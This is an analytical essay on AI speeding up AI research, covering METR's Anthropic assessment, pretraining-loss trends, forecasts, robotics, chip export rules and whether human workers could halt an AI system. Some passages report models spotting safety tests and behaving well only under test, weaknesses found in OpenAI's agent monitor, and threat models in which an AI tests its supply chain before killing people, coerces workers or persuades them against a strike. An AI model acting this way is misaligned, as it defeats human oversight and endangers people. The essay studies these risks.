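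The steps in the table follow Weston and Foerster's account of the research cycle, with a final step added for choosing what goes into the next large model.

| Step | Who does it at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choose a problem | Mostly researchers |
| Think of a method | Mostly researchers, with some ideas from AI |
| Design an experiment | Researchers, with help from AI |
| Write the code | Mostly AI, with people steering it |
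| Run the experiment | Researchers and AI agents, which handle many of the shorter tasks alone |
| Analyse the results | Researchers and AI together |
| Decide what goes into the next large model | Researchers and managers |

These entries are approximate, and practice differs between companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of METR's recent study of Anthropic, notes that the study gives no separate figures for the stages of model training. But METR did find that AI working entirely by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Researchers at the company told METR about "signs of life", early results suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

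### When better AI speeds up research

If AI did all of this work, progress might speed up or slow down, because two effects pull in opposite directions. Better software lets the same chips do more AI research. But researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. A simple model from the economics of growth combines the two:

*growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)*

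Here *S* is software efficiency (the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do), *R* is research effort, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much additional effort helps. If *λ* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.8, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work, doubling the effort multiplies the rate by only 1.74. The exponent *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

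While people do the research, *R* depends on how many of them a company can hire. Once AI does it, *R* grows with *S*, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If *R* is proportional to *S*, the formula becomes

*growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β)*

with a new constant *c*. Progress therefore accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β* and slows down if it is smaller.

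Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so efficiency doubles roughly every eight months. If automated research begins at this pace, with a *λ* of 0.8 and a *β* of 0.5, the first doubling takes 8 months, the second 6.5 and the third 5.3. The times shrink so quickly that an infinite number of doublings would fit into about three and a half years.

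Genewein and colleagues call this kind of growth hyperbolic. It can't continue to infinity in the real world, and they expect frictions to make it level off long before then. Nobody knows when growth from automated AI research, which has only just begun, would level off.

If *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.8, the first three doublings take 8, 9.8 and 12.1 months. AI still does all the research and the software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Full automation alone is therefore not enough to cause an explosion. This slower process might still eventually lead to a pure machine superintelligence, so the exponents affect when it arrives more than whether it is possible.

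### Computing power and experiments

The model has so far assumed that more AI researchers are all a laboratory needs. They also need computing power to test their ideas. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it, researchers without computing power can't find out which of their ideas work, and computing power without researchers has nothing worth running. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

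*software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45*

Doubling both doubles the rate of progress, but doubling the labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46. By this formula, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the rate. Kwa guessed the same figure.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are hard to reconcile with this. According to METR, staff reported a productivity gain of about four times in Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model, which would imply overall progress 2.1 times as fast. But Anthropic put the overall gain "well short of" two. Either the staff overestimated their gains or the formula overstates the effect on overall progress. In the same report, only 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the tools around it.

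Limited computing power can reverse the result of the growth model. Suppose research effort *R* combines labour and computing power in these proportions, and the stock of chips is fixed. When *S* doubles, the labour doubles but the chips don't, so *R* grows only as *S*^0.55. Progress then accelerates only if 0.55 × *λ* is greater than *β*. In the first example, 0.55 × 0.8 is 0.44, which is less than 0.5, so each of the laboratory's doublings would take longer than the last instead of less time.

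It could avoid this by buying more chips. Genewein and colleagues report that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and spending on computing power by a factor of about 2.5. But this growth depends on factories and power stations, which software can't multiply by itself.

More efficient software may also reduce the number of chips each experiment needs. If a test that needed 1,000 chips now needs 500, the same chips can test twice as many ideas. This is very useful if small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models. It helps much less if a new idea has to be tested in a model close to the size of the largest one, because the largest models keep growing.

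In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate whether labour can replace computing power in AI research. In their basic model, it could do so readily. When they accounted for the growing size of the largest experiments, labour and computing power were complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other. The data were too limited to show which model is right, so nobody can yet say with confidence that automated research would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

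### A small human share

People can also limit the speed. If they must do a share *h* of the original work at their usual pace, and machines do the rest *k* times faster, then

*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ k)*

For instance, a ten-week research project might include one week of decisions that only a person may make. If AI does the other nine weeks' work 50 times faster, in a little over a day, the whole project takes just over eight days, which is about 8.5 times faster. Even if the AI worked instantly, the person's week would remain, so the project could be at most ten times faster.

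| Share of the work left to people | Speed-up if the rest is 50 times faster | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 1% | 33.6 | 100 |
| None | 50 | No limit from people |

The calculation assumes that the steps happen one after another and that people's role stays the same. In practice, agents can work on something else while they wait for a decision, and a manager who used to approve every experiment may start to require approval only for the expensive ones.

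Kwa applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's code. If researchers originally spent half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of useful code needed a fixed amount of that work, no coding tool could more than double their output. Output actually rose eightfold. So either the other work limits output less rigidly than this reasoning assumes, or much of the new code is of little value.

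The table also explains a criticism in METR's (2026) review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. With people still doing a tenth of the work, research could already run more than eight times as fast.

Conversely, a measured speed-up is weak evidence of how much a laboratory depends on its researchers. The laboratory would be about twice as fast if machines did half the work 50 times faster, or if they did all of it twice as fast. Without the researchers, work would stop in the first case but continue in the second.

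### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence about research speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

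The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

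METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over the old rate of progress, and without AI Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate rather than 1.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Tadepalli objects that part of the acceleration comes from additional computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration if the effect of this purchase is counted separately. The split is partly a matter of accounting, since some of that effect should also be attributed to AI, which made the purchase worthwhile. But it matters for forecasts, because another doubling would require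 more chips as well as better AI.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is that Anthropic may have sped up mainly because it adopted the training behind reasoning models later than OpenAI did. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Their rise roughly coincided with an earlier acceleration in April 2024, when the best score on the Epoch index began to rise almost twice as fast, according to Epoch AI, the research institute behind the index. Nostalgebraist attributes that acceleration to OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

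This would explain the size of the change even if AI had not helped with the research, and METR thought that other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The next year or two should help show which explanation is better. If Anthropic was only catching up, its progress should settle at the new rate. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the rate should keep rising unless limited computing power or harder problems hold it back.

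Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the information could help other developers go faster. The benchmarks are also becoming less useful as models approach the maximum scores, and METR was uncertain how well progress on them reflects ability in less clearly defined work.

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August the company published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company admitted in a private version that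 the factor might exceed two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

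On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended IPO filing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The announcement is therefore a forecast by people with access to the private data, and it adds no new measurement to METR's.

### Google DeepMind's figures

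In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but DeepMind's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and DeepMind credited this to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them.

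That 88 per cent is a share of code changes, not of working time. A change that a programmer redirected with one sentence counts as much as one that took the programmer a week. If people had to do 88 per cent of the work at their old pace, research could never become more than 1.14 times as fast, however good the AI. But if each of those changes needs only a minute of someone's attention, people may hardly slow the work. Still, a person was involved in most of the changes, so the research was far from running without researchers.

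A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, in an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term for AI that helps to build its successors, which can include AI that people direct at every step. His claim is therefore compatible with people still steering most of the code, but this definition doesn't explain why he saw a major effect when the October report had found no significant speed-up. The report is the stronger evidence because it gave figures, though it may already have been out of date.

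### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

In November, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper argued that the best way to follow AI progress is to measure how well models predict unseen data after pretraining, the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

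The measure is called pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. For every token in a text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and

*loss = −(average of log p)*

so a lower loss means better predictions. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, this means that the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 per cent.

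Pretraining loss has begun to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the published losses of 13 OpenAI models, all measured on the same unseen sample of the company's own code. It fitted two straight lines, which met in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

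AI systems doing research may have caused the change. Huxiu reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, contributed to the company's insights about pretraining. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a more ordinary explanation. For two years OpenAI had failed to train substantially larger models, while its researchers went on making discoveries. When it solved its training problems in early 2026, it could apply two years of discoveries at once, using computing power that was already available. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks another explanation should be accepted only if it is better than this one. Too few models have appeared since February for the data to rule it out.

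The shape of the curve may also be misleading. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. OpenAI admits that the sample of unseen text is small. It also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which can alter the score even if the model predicts equally well.

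Pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that this loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

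The mismatch has continued since February. OpenAI's loss has departed sharply from its old trend, while two broad indices of capability have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that METR published on December 5 to explain this. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but in most tests of ability a model can write many tokens before it settles on an answer, and models may differ in how much this helps them. Until somebody explains the mismatch, a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls should not be read as a sevenfold change in how fast AI is becoming more useful.

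### Research with people and AI together

Weston and Foerster think companies should build AI systems specifically to collaborate with researchers, from choosing problems to analysing errors, instead of trying to automate the researchers' work. They argue that this approach, which they call "co-improvement", would be faster than automation. They note that advances such as training large networks on labelled images, or training chatbots on people's ratings, came only after researchers had spent a long time on smaller results and dead ends. In their view, a system that helped people search would lead to the next such advance sooner.

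The evidence from 2026 supports part of this. Whatever share of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, it came from AI working with researchers, so collaboration is probably faster than people working alone. As long as AI can't make the most important contributions to training by itself, removing the researchers would slow the work down. But Weston and Foerster also claim that collaboration is faster than full automation. No company has shown that it can run the whole research process without people, so there is no fully automated research to compare with collaboration.

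Once AI can do every step, collaborating with people may slow research a lot. If the AI also did the person's tenth of the ten-week project, the whole project could run 50 times faster. Leaving that tenth to a person reduces the speed-up to 8.5 times, so the research takes almost six times as long. The delay could still be worthwhile if the person's decisions were much better than the AI's, or if they prevented a disaster.

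Their argument about safety, that people can notice when the goal is wrong, is stronger, but it depends on people being able to see how a model really behaves. METR's notes describe a study of 19 tests of good behaviour and 36 of ability. It found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a situation looks fake. A model that recognises a safety test might behave well only during the test. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use.

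Keeping people in the process therefore does not guarantee that they understand it. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a certain standard. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included its loss curve. He wrote that because nobody is sure how to make AI behave as intended, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But he thought that a limit on loss alone would have drawbacks. According to Lorica, one is that companies would have an incentive to get more from reinforcement learning instead, which has its own safety problems.

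Weston and Foerster also expect co-improvement, like self-improvement, to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself, although people would have guided each step and learned more along the way. So even if companies followed their advice, the result might still be a machine that doesn't need researchers.

### Forecasts

The people who expect major changes soon are often forecasting different things.

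Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses "Minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive task that people can typically do. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that in late November he put the chance of this before 2028 at more than 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65 per cent. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he expected such a system within two to three years and was moving his estimate earlier. His definition excludes a system that could not invent a theory as original as general relativity, so the two forecasts are compatible.

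| Forecaster | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can | More than 50% likely before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years of October 2026 |
| Pachocki | An "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining | Conceivably as soon as 2027 |
| Cotra | Superintelligence, if the acceleration compounds | Within a year of November 2026 |
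| Kwa | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |

Cotra calls her date a naive extrapolation, not a prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly concludes that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, and notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. In the growth model, both extrapolations require *λ* to remain greater than *β* after allowing for computing power. One year of faster progress, with several possible causes, is not enough to establish that.

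Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace since February, loss could fall from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months. At the earlier pace, it would take around three years. If gw is right that OpenAI has been using up a backlog of old discoveries, the faster pace may not last even five or six months.

Kwa's estimate of 2032 comes from a deliberately simple model with eight parameters. He published it in February 2026, before most of the year's acceleration, so the same method might now give an earlier date. An undated summary of METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* is also more cautious. It suggests that, if trends continue, AI agents may within a decade match human researchers on challenging, months-long projects. It adds that, under some economic models, many years of progress would then happen within months.

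Others doubt that there will be a sudden change. Genewein and colleagues cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology". On this view, even human-level AI might affect society about as much as the internet did, and slowly enough for people to adapt. The philosopher David Thorstad considers sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that current methods may reach their natural limits by the end of the decade. Results in mathematics during 2026 make an early limit on ability less likely, but they are little evidence of how quickly companies and governments will change the way they work.

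Legg's and Hassabis's milestones are also well short of superintelligence in the strict sense. A machine that matched a typical person would not outperform a research field of tens of thousands of experts, though its owners could run many copies. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a company that could run 1,000 AI researchers could run 64,000 three years later for the same money. Whether these would outperform the human field depends on how good they are, how well they work together and, for many tasks, information that no computer holds. According to Huxiu, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks superintelligence is arriving but that AI still lacks specialist know-how, working pipelines and experiments. AI researchers can run many of their own experiments inside a data centre,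 but a new battery or vaccine has to be tested in a laboratory.

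## The physical work that machines still need people for

An AI system that did all of its own research would still need people to keep it running. Even a pure machine superintelligence would lack material independence, because it would eventually stop if people stopped doing that work.

### From the data centre to the mine

Technicians in data centres replace the chips, fans and power supplies that fail, and other workers maintain the grid that supplies the electricity. New chips come from specialised factories, or fabs, which depend on a few companies for their machines. All of these depend on miners and drivers. Truthdig's *$9 Trillion Collapse Machine*, an article highly critical of the AI industry, estimates that a data centre needs 30,000 tons of copper per gigawatt of power. It also reports that helium production in Qatar has stopped, and that repairs after an Iranian drone attack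 will take years.

The table gives rough estimates of how long a large AI system could keep running if one group of people stopped work and everyone else carried on. The chip lifetime of about five to seven years comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, and the other figures are guesses.

| Who stops work | What fails first | How long the system could run | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
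| Data-centre technicians | Cooling, power supplies and individual chips | Weeks to months, with fewer working machines each week | Guess |
| Power-station and grid workers | The electricity supply | Hours to weeks, including a few days on stored diesel | Guess |
| Fab workers | The supply of new chips | Five to seven years | Lifetime of existing chips |
| Makers of equipment for fabs | Spare parts for the fabs, then new chips | Six to ten years | Lifetime of existing chips, plus a guess |
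| Miners and transport workers | Fuel deliveries, then materials for chips | Weeks if the electricity comes from delivered fuel, otherwise years | Guess |

If everybody stopped working at once, the system would last only as long as it could go without the most urgent work, which is probably days or weeks. A site with its own solar panels and batteries might keep running until something broke that no machine could replace.

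A shortage of new chips would take effect much more slowly. If the number of chips companies install grows 2.5-fold each year, in line with spending on computing power, about 60 per cent of all chips are less than a year old. If chips last six years, more than half would still work five years after the last delivery. Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra's newsletter, adds that AI systems could at first multiply by fitting more copies of themselves onto the same hardware. Eventually they would run out of such improvements and need more chips.

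Some of the work in this supply chain is mental. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, discuss what would happen if every employee in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine working properly, and much of this knowledge is hard to write down.

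A machine that did all its own physics and mathematics would still lack cognitive independence if it needed better chips to improve and making those chips depended on what human engineers know.

### Robots in 2026

Even so, machines may well stop needing people for thinking long before they stop needing them for physical work. Anyone can copy a program in minutes, but a factory has to build every robot. Developers could also train language models on the internet, but nobody has a comparable record of physical skills, such as how hard to grip a wet bolt.

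The best general-purpose robots are still unreliable. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure, a Californian company, tested its humanoid robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. The robots completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials. The rate was only 9 per cent for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour.

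Soft materials are also hard for robots to handle in factories. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) explains that a robot separating two pieces of fabric will distort them if it uses too much force and fail to grip them if it uses too little. Robots from Aitu, a sewing technology company, are now attempting this task in Chinese garment factories.

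Figure's comparison suggests that poor control holds robots back more than poor bodies do, since the data made such a large difference. Cotra leans towards the same view. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, and have since used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. If a skilled person can do a job through a machine, the machine's body is good enough and it lacks only the control to do the job without a person.

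Lee's doubts about durability are harder to answer by pointing to remote-controlled machines, because people maintain those machines as well as operate them. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades and heal from minor injuries on its own.

Even good robots would take years to build in large numbers. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, mostly for research or marketing. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. Each humanoid also needs 20 to 40 reducers, gears that lower a motor's speed to increase its turning force, and the world currently makes enough reducers for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière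 conclude that if robots suddenly became much more useful at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. This assumes that people still run the factories and that robots do little to help build other robots.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, though nobody has counted them. A robot that never rested would work about as many hours a week as four people, so ten million perfect robots could in principle replace forty million workers. Replacing them within a decade is therefore conceivable, but the robots would have to be far more capable and durable than the ones that fold towels today.

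Companies may also keep people for the last part of a job because it is cheaper. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs, while a person carries over the parts or repairs the machine. He estimates that this would take at least millions of people, spread across the world because someone has to be on site when, for example, a machine at a mine in Chile gets stuck.

Physical workers might lose the thinking part of their jobs before the manual part. Cotra and Lee imagine people with cameras and earpieces who follow an AI system's instructions. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. Such a system would have learned what the fab engineers know but would still need them to do the physical work.

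### The embodied bottleneck

Even unlimited numbers of perfect robots would have to wait for experiments to finish. Genewein and colleagues call the requirement that new concepts be validated against physical reality the "embodied bottleneck". An AI system might propose a thousand new battery materials in an afternoon, but it can't make a chemical reaction run at the speed of a computer. Moving heavy objects also takes time, and some things, such as new organisms, are too complex to simulate precisely for long.

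In an automated laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, so work can continue all night. If 100 week-long experiments are independent, a laboratory with 100 benches can finish them in a week. If they come in ten rounds, each depending on the results of the previous one, they take ten weeks however fast the software runs. Greater intelligence could help most by producing a better theory, which might reduce the ten rounds to three.

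AI is currently better at proposing experiments than at carrying them out. Genewein and colleagues mention a system whose agents compare hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs in tournaments, but a person or machine still has to test the winning hypotheses on living cells. Automated laboratories also need people to restock them and fix jammed equipment.

The need for physical work also slows recursive self-improvement, because better chips have to be made in a factory. Genewein and colleagues think this need could limit the growth of intelligence to the pace of experimental science if AI systems need contact with the physical world to form new concepts. The effect would be much smaller for research that needs only a computer.

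Having to wait for reactions limits how fast a machine could make discoveries, but people have to wait for the same reactions, so this doesn't mean the machine needs them. DeepMind's test of superintelligence gives the machine at most one year, a tenth of the time the experts get. If the only way to evaluate a treatment is to follow patients for five years, no machine could pass on that problem. The test may have to leave out such problems, or count them among the few exceptions that "virtually all" allows.

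### An economy that builds its own workers

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, asks how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work, including the work of building more machines. In the simplest case there is only one kind of machine. If each one produces *a* new machines a year and a share *d* of them wears out, then

*doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ (a − d)*

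If 100 machines can build 80 more in a year and 10 wear out, *a* − *d* is 0.7 and the number doubles in about a year. Binder did the equivalent calculation for 402 American industries, using 2017 government tables of what each industry buys from the others and what equipment it owns. He also found a doubling time of about a year, or somewhat longer but well under two years when he included construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and has no workers for additional factories.

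The calculation assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do and operate robots well enough to do the physical work. It doesn't assume superintelligence or any other new technology. Growth would start slowly because the world has few suitable robots. Total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four years. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Binder argued that scarce raw materials would not strictly limit growth.

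This shows that a self-building economy could grow quickly once it existed, but it is weaker evidence about when one could exist. The tables include purchases of steel and electricity but not the knowledge of the engineers in Taiwan. In reply to a related objection, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. But the larger economy would still stop if those people refused to work, so fast growth is possible without material independence.

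Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. In January 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

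Lee bases his scepticism largely on delivery robots and self-driving cars, which worked well in trials and then spread slowly. But delivering lunches is not very profitable, and AI companies would pay much more for faster chip production. Cotra also thinks a superintelligence might do without humanoid robots by designing tiny machines, perhaps similar to bacteria, that reproduce from common elements. Nobody has shown that this would work. Ten years looks possible if capable robots arrive in the next three or four, but the evidence from 2026 does not show that they will.

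### Whether people could refuse

Until then, people might be able to stop a machine by refusing to work for it. In a limited version of this argument, AI Impacts says that an AI system with long-term goals would need to test whether it could run its whole supply chain before killing everyone, because it would also be killing the people who kept it running. Such a test would be easier to detect than a lie about its intentions. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine would attack suddenly, but stopping one that people had merely come to distrust would require many workers to act together.

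The number of workers who would have to refuse depends on how the work is arranged. If only one company makes an essential part, its workers can stop production by themselves, but if many sites can do the same job, the workers at every site have to refuse. Suppose a system can run in any of 20 data centres, and the staff at each have a 90 per cent chance of shutting it down, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 shut it down is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

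A refusal by fab workers or equipment makers would be the hardest to get around, but would take years to reach its full effect. Power-station workers could act within hours, but they would also cut off hospitals and homes unless they could disconnect the data centres separately.

Many workers would not know they had a choice to make. A copper miner in Chile works for wages and can't tell whose data centre the copper will end up in. AI systems might be able to pay those wages. Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that even systems of roughly human ability could come to outnumber people and have more resources. Automation also makes coercion easier. Cotra notes that once a system needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors may be enough.

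AI systems could also persuade people to keep working. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something neutral. The AI changed opinions more than every group of people did:

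| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against an AI held to human speed and length | 0.0 |

The last row suggests that the AI won mainly by providing more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when it could write freely and about 12 when it could not. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

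In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The effects faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

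Persuading a stranger to give away pennies is much easier than persuading an engineer to help a machine she fears. Friends and colleagues may also have more influence on her than a chatbot. But a system trying to prevent a strike might only need to keep enough people undecided, and it could talk to them every day.

### Chips and their location

Another objection to the veto is that if one country shuts down an AI program, the program can move to another. The chips it runs on cannot move this way, and a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 relies on that difference.

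Chinese companies could get around limits on chip exports by using chips in other countries over the internet. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department bureau that controls exports, says its interim final rule aims to close this route. BIS calls the chips "super intelligence" chips, although they also run ordinary AI. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, suppliers now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

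The threshold is a total processing performance of 12,000,000, which combines chip speed with the size of the numbers the chips handle. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, would reach it. Linked data centres count together, so spreading the work over several sites does not avoid the rule. The rule also applies if a data centre changes customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also extends licensing to chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain American companies.

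The rule is a few weeks old, so there is no evidence yet that it works. It shows that the United States expects to influence who can use AI, even on other continents, by controlling hardware. Controlling hardware could also limit where an AI system moves, because a copy can cross a border in minutes but is useless without enough chips on the other side. This control depends on a supply chain with few alternatives and would weaken if another country learned to make comparable chips without American technology.

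## Who holds authority when no people are inside the system

A government that can withhold chips can stop an AI system, but it may have little say in what the system does while it runs. Authority is the recognised right to make a decision and have it followed, while control is the practical power to determine what happens. A thief with the administrator's password has control without authority. If the supermarket's agents make a million decisions a day and the directors read a one-page summary each Friday, the directors have full authority but little control.

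In an organisation of people, authority and control mostly go together, because a leader's control consists largely of other people recognising her authority. If the board dismisses a manager, the warehouse staff will ignore her orders, but software that checks only her password will keep carrying them out until somebody cancels the password.

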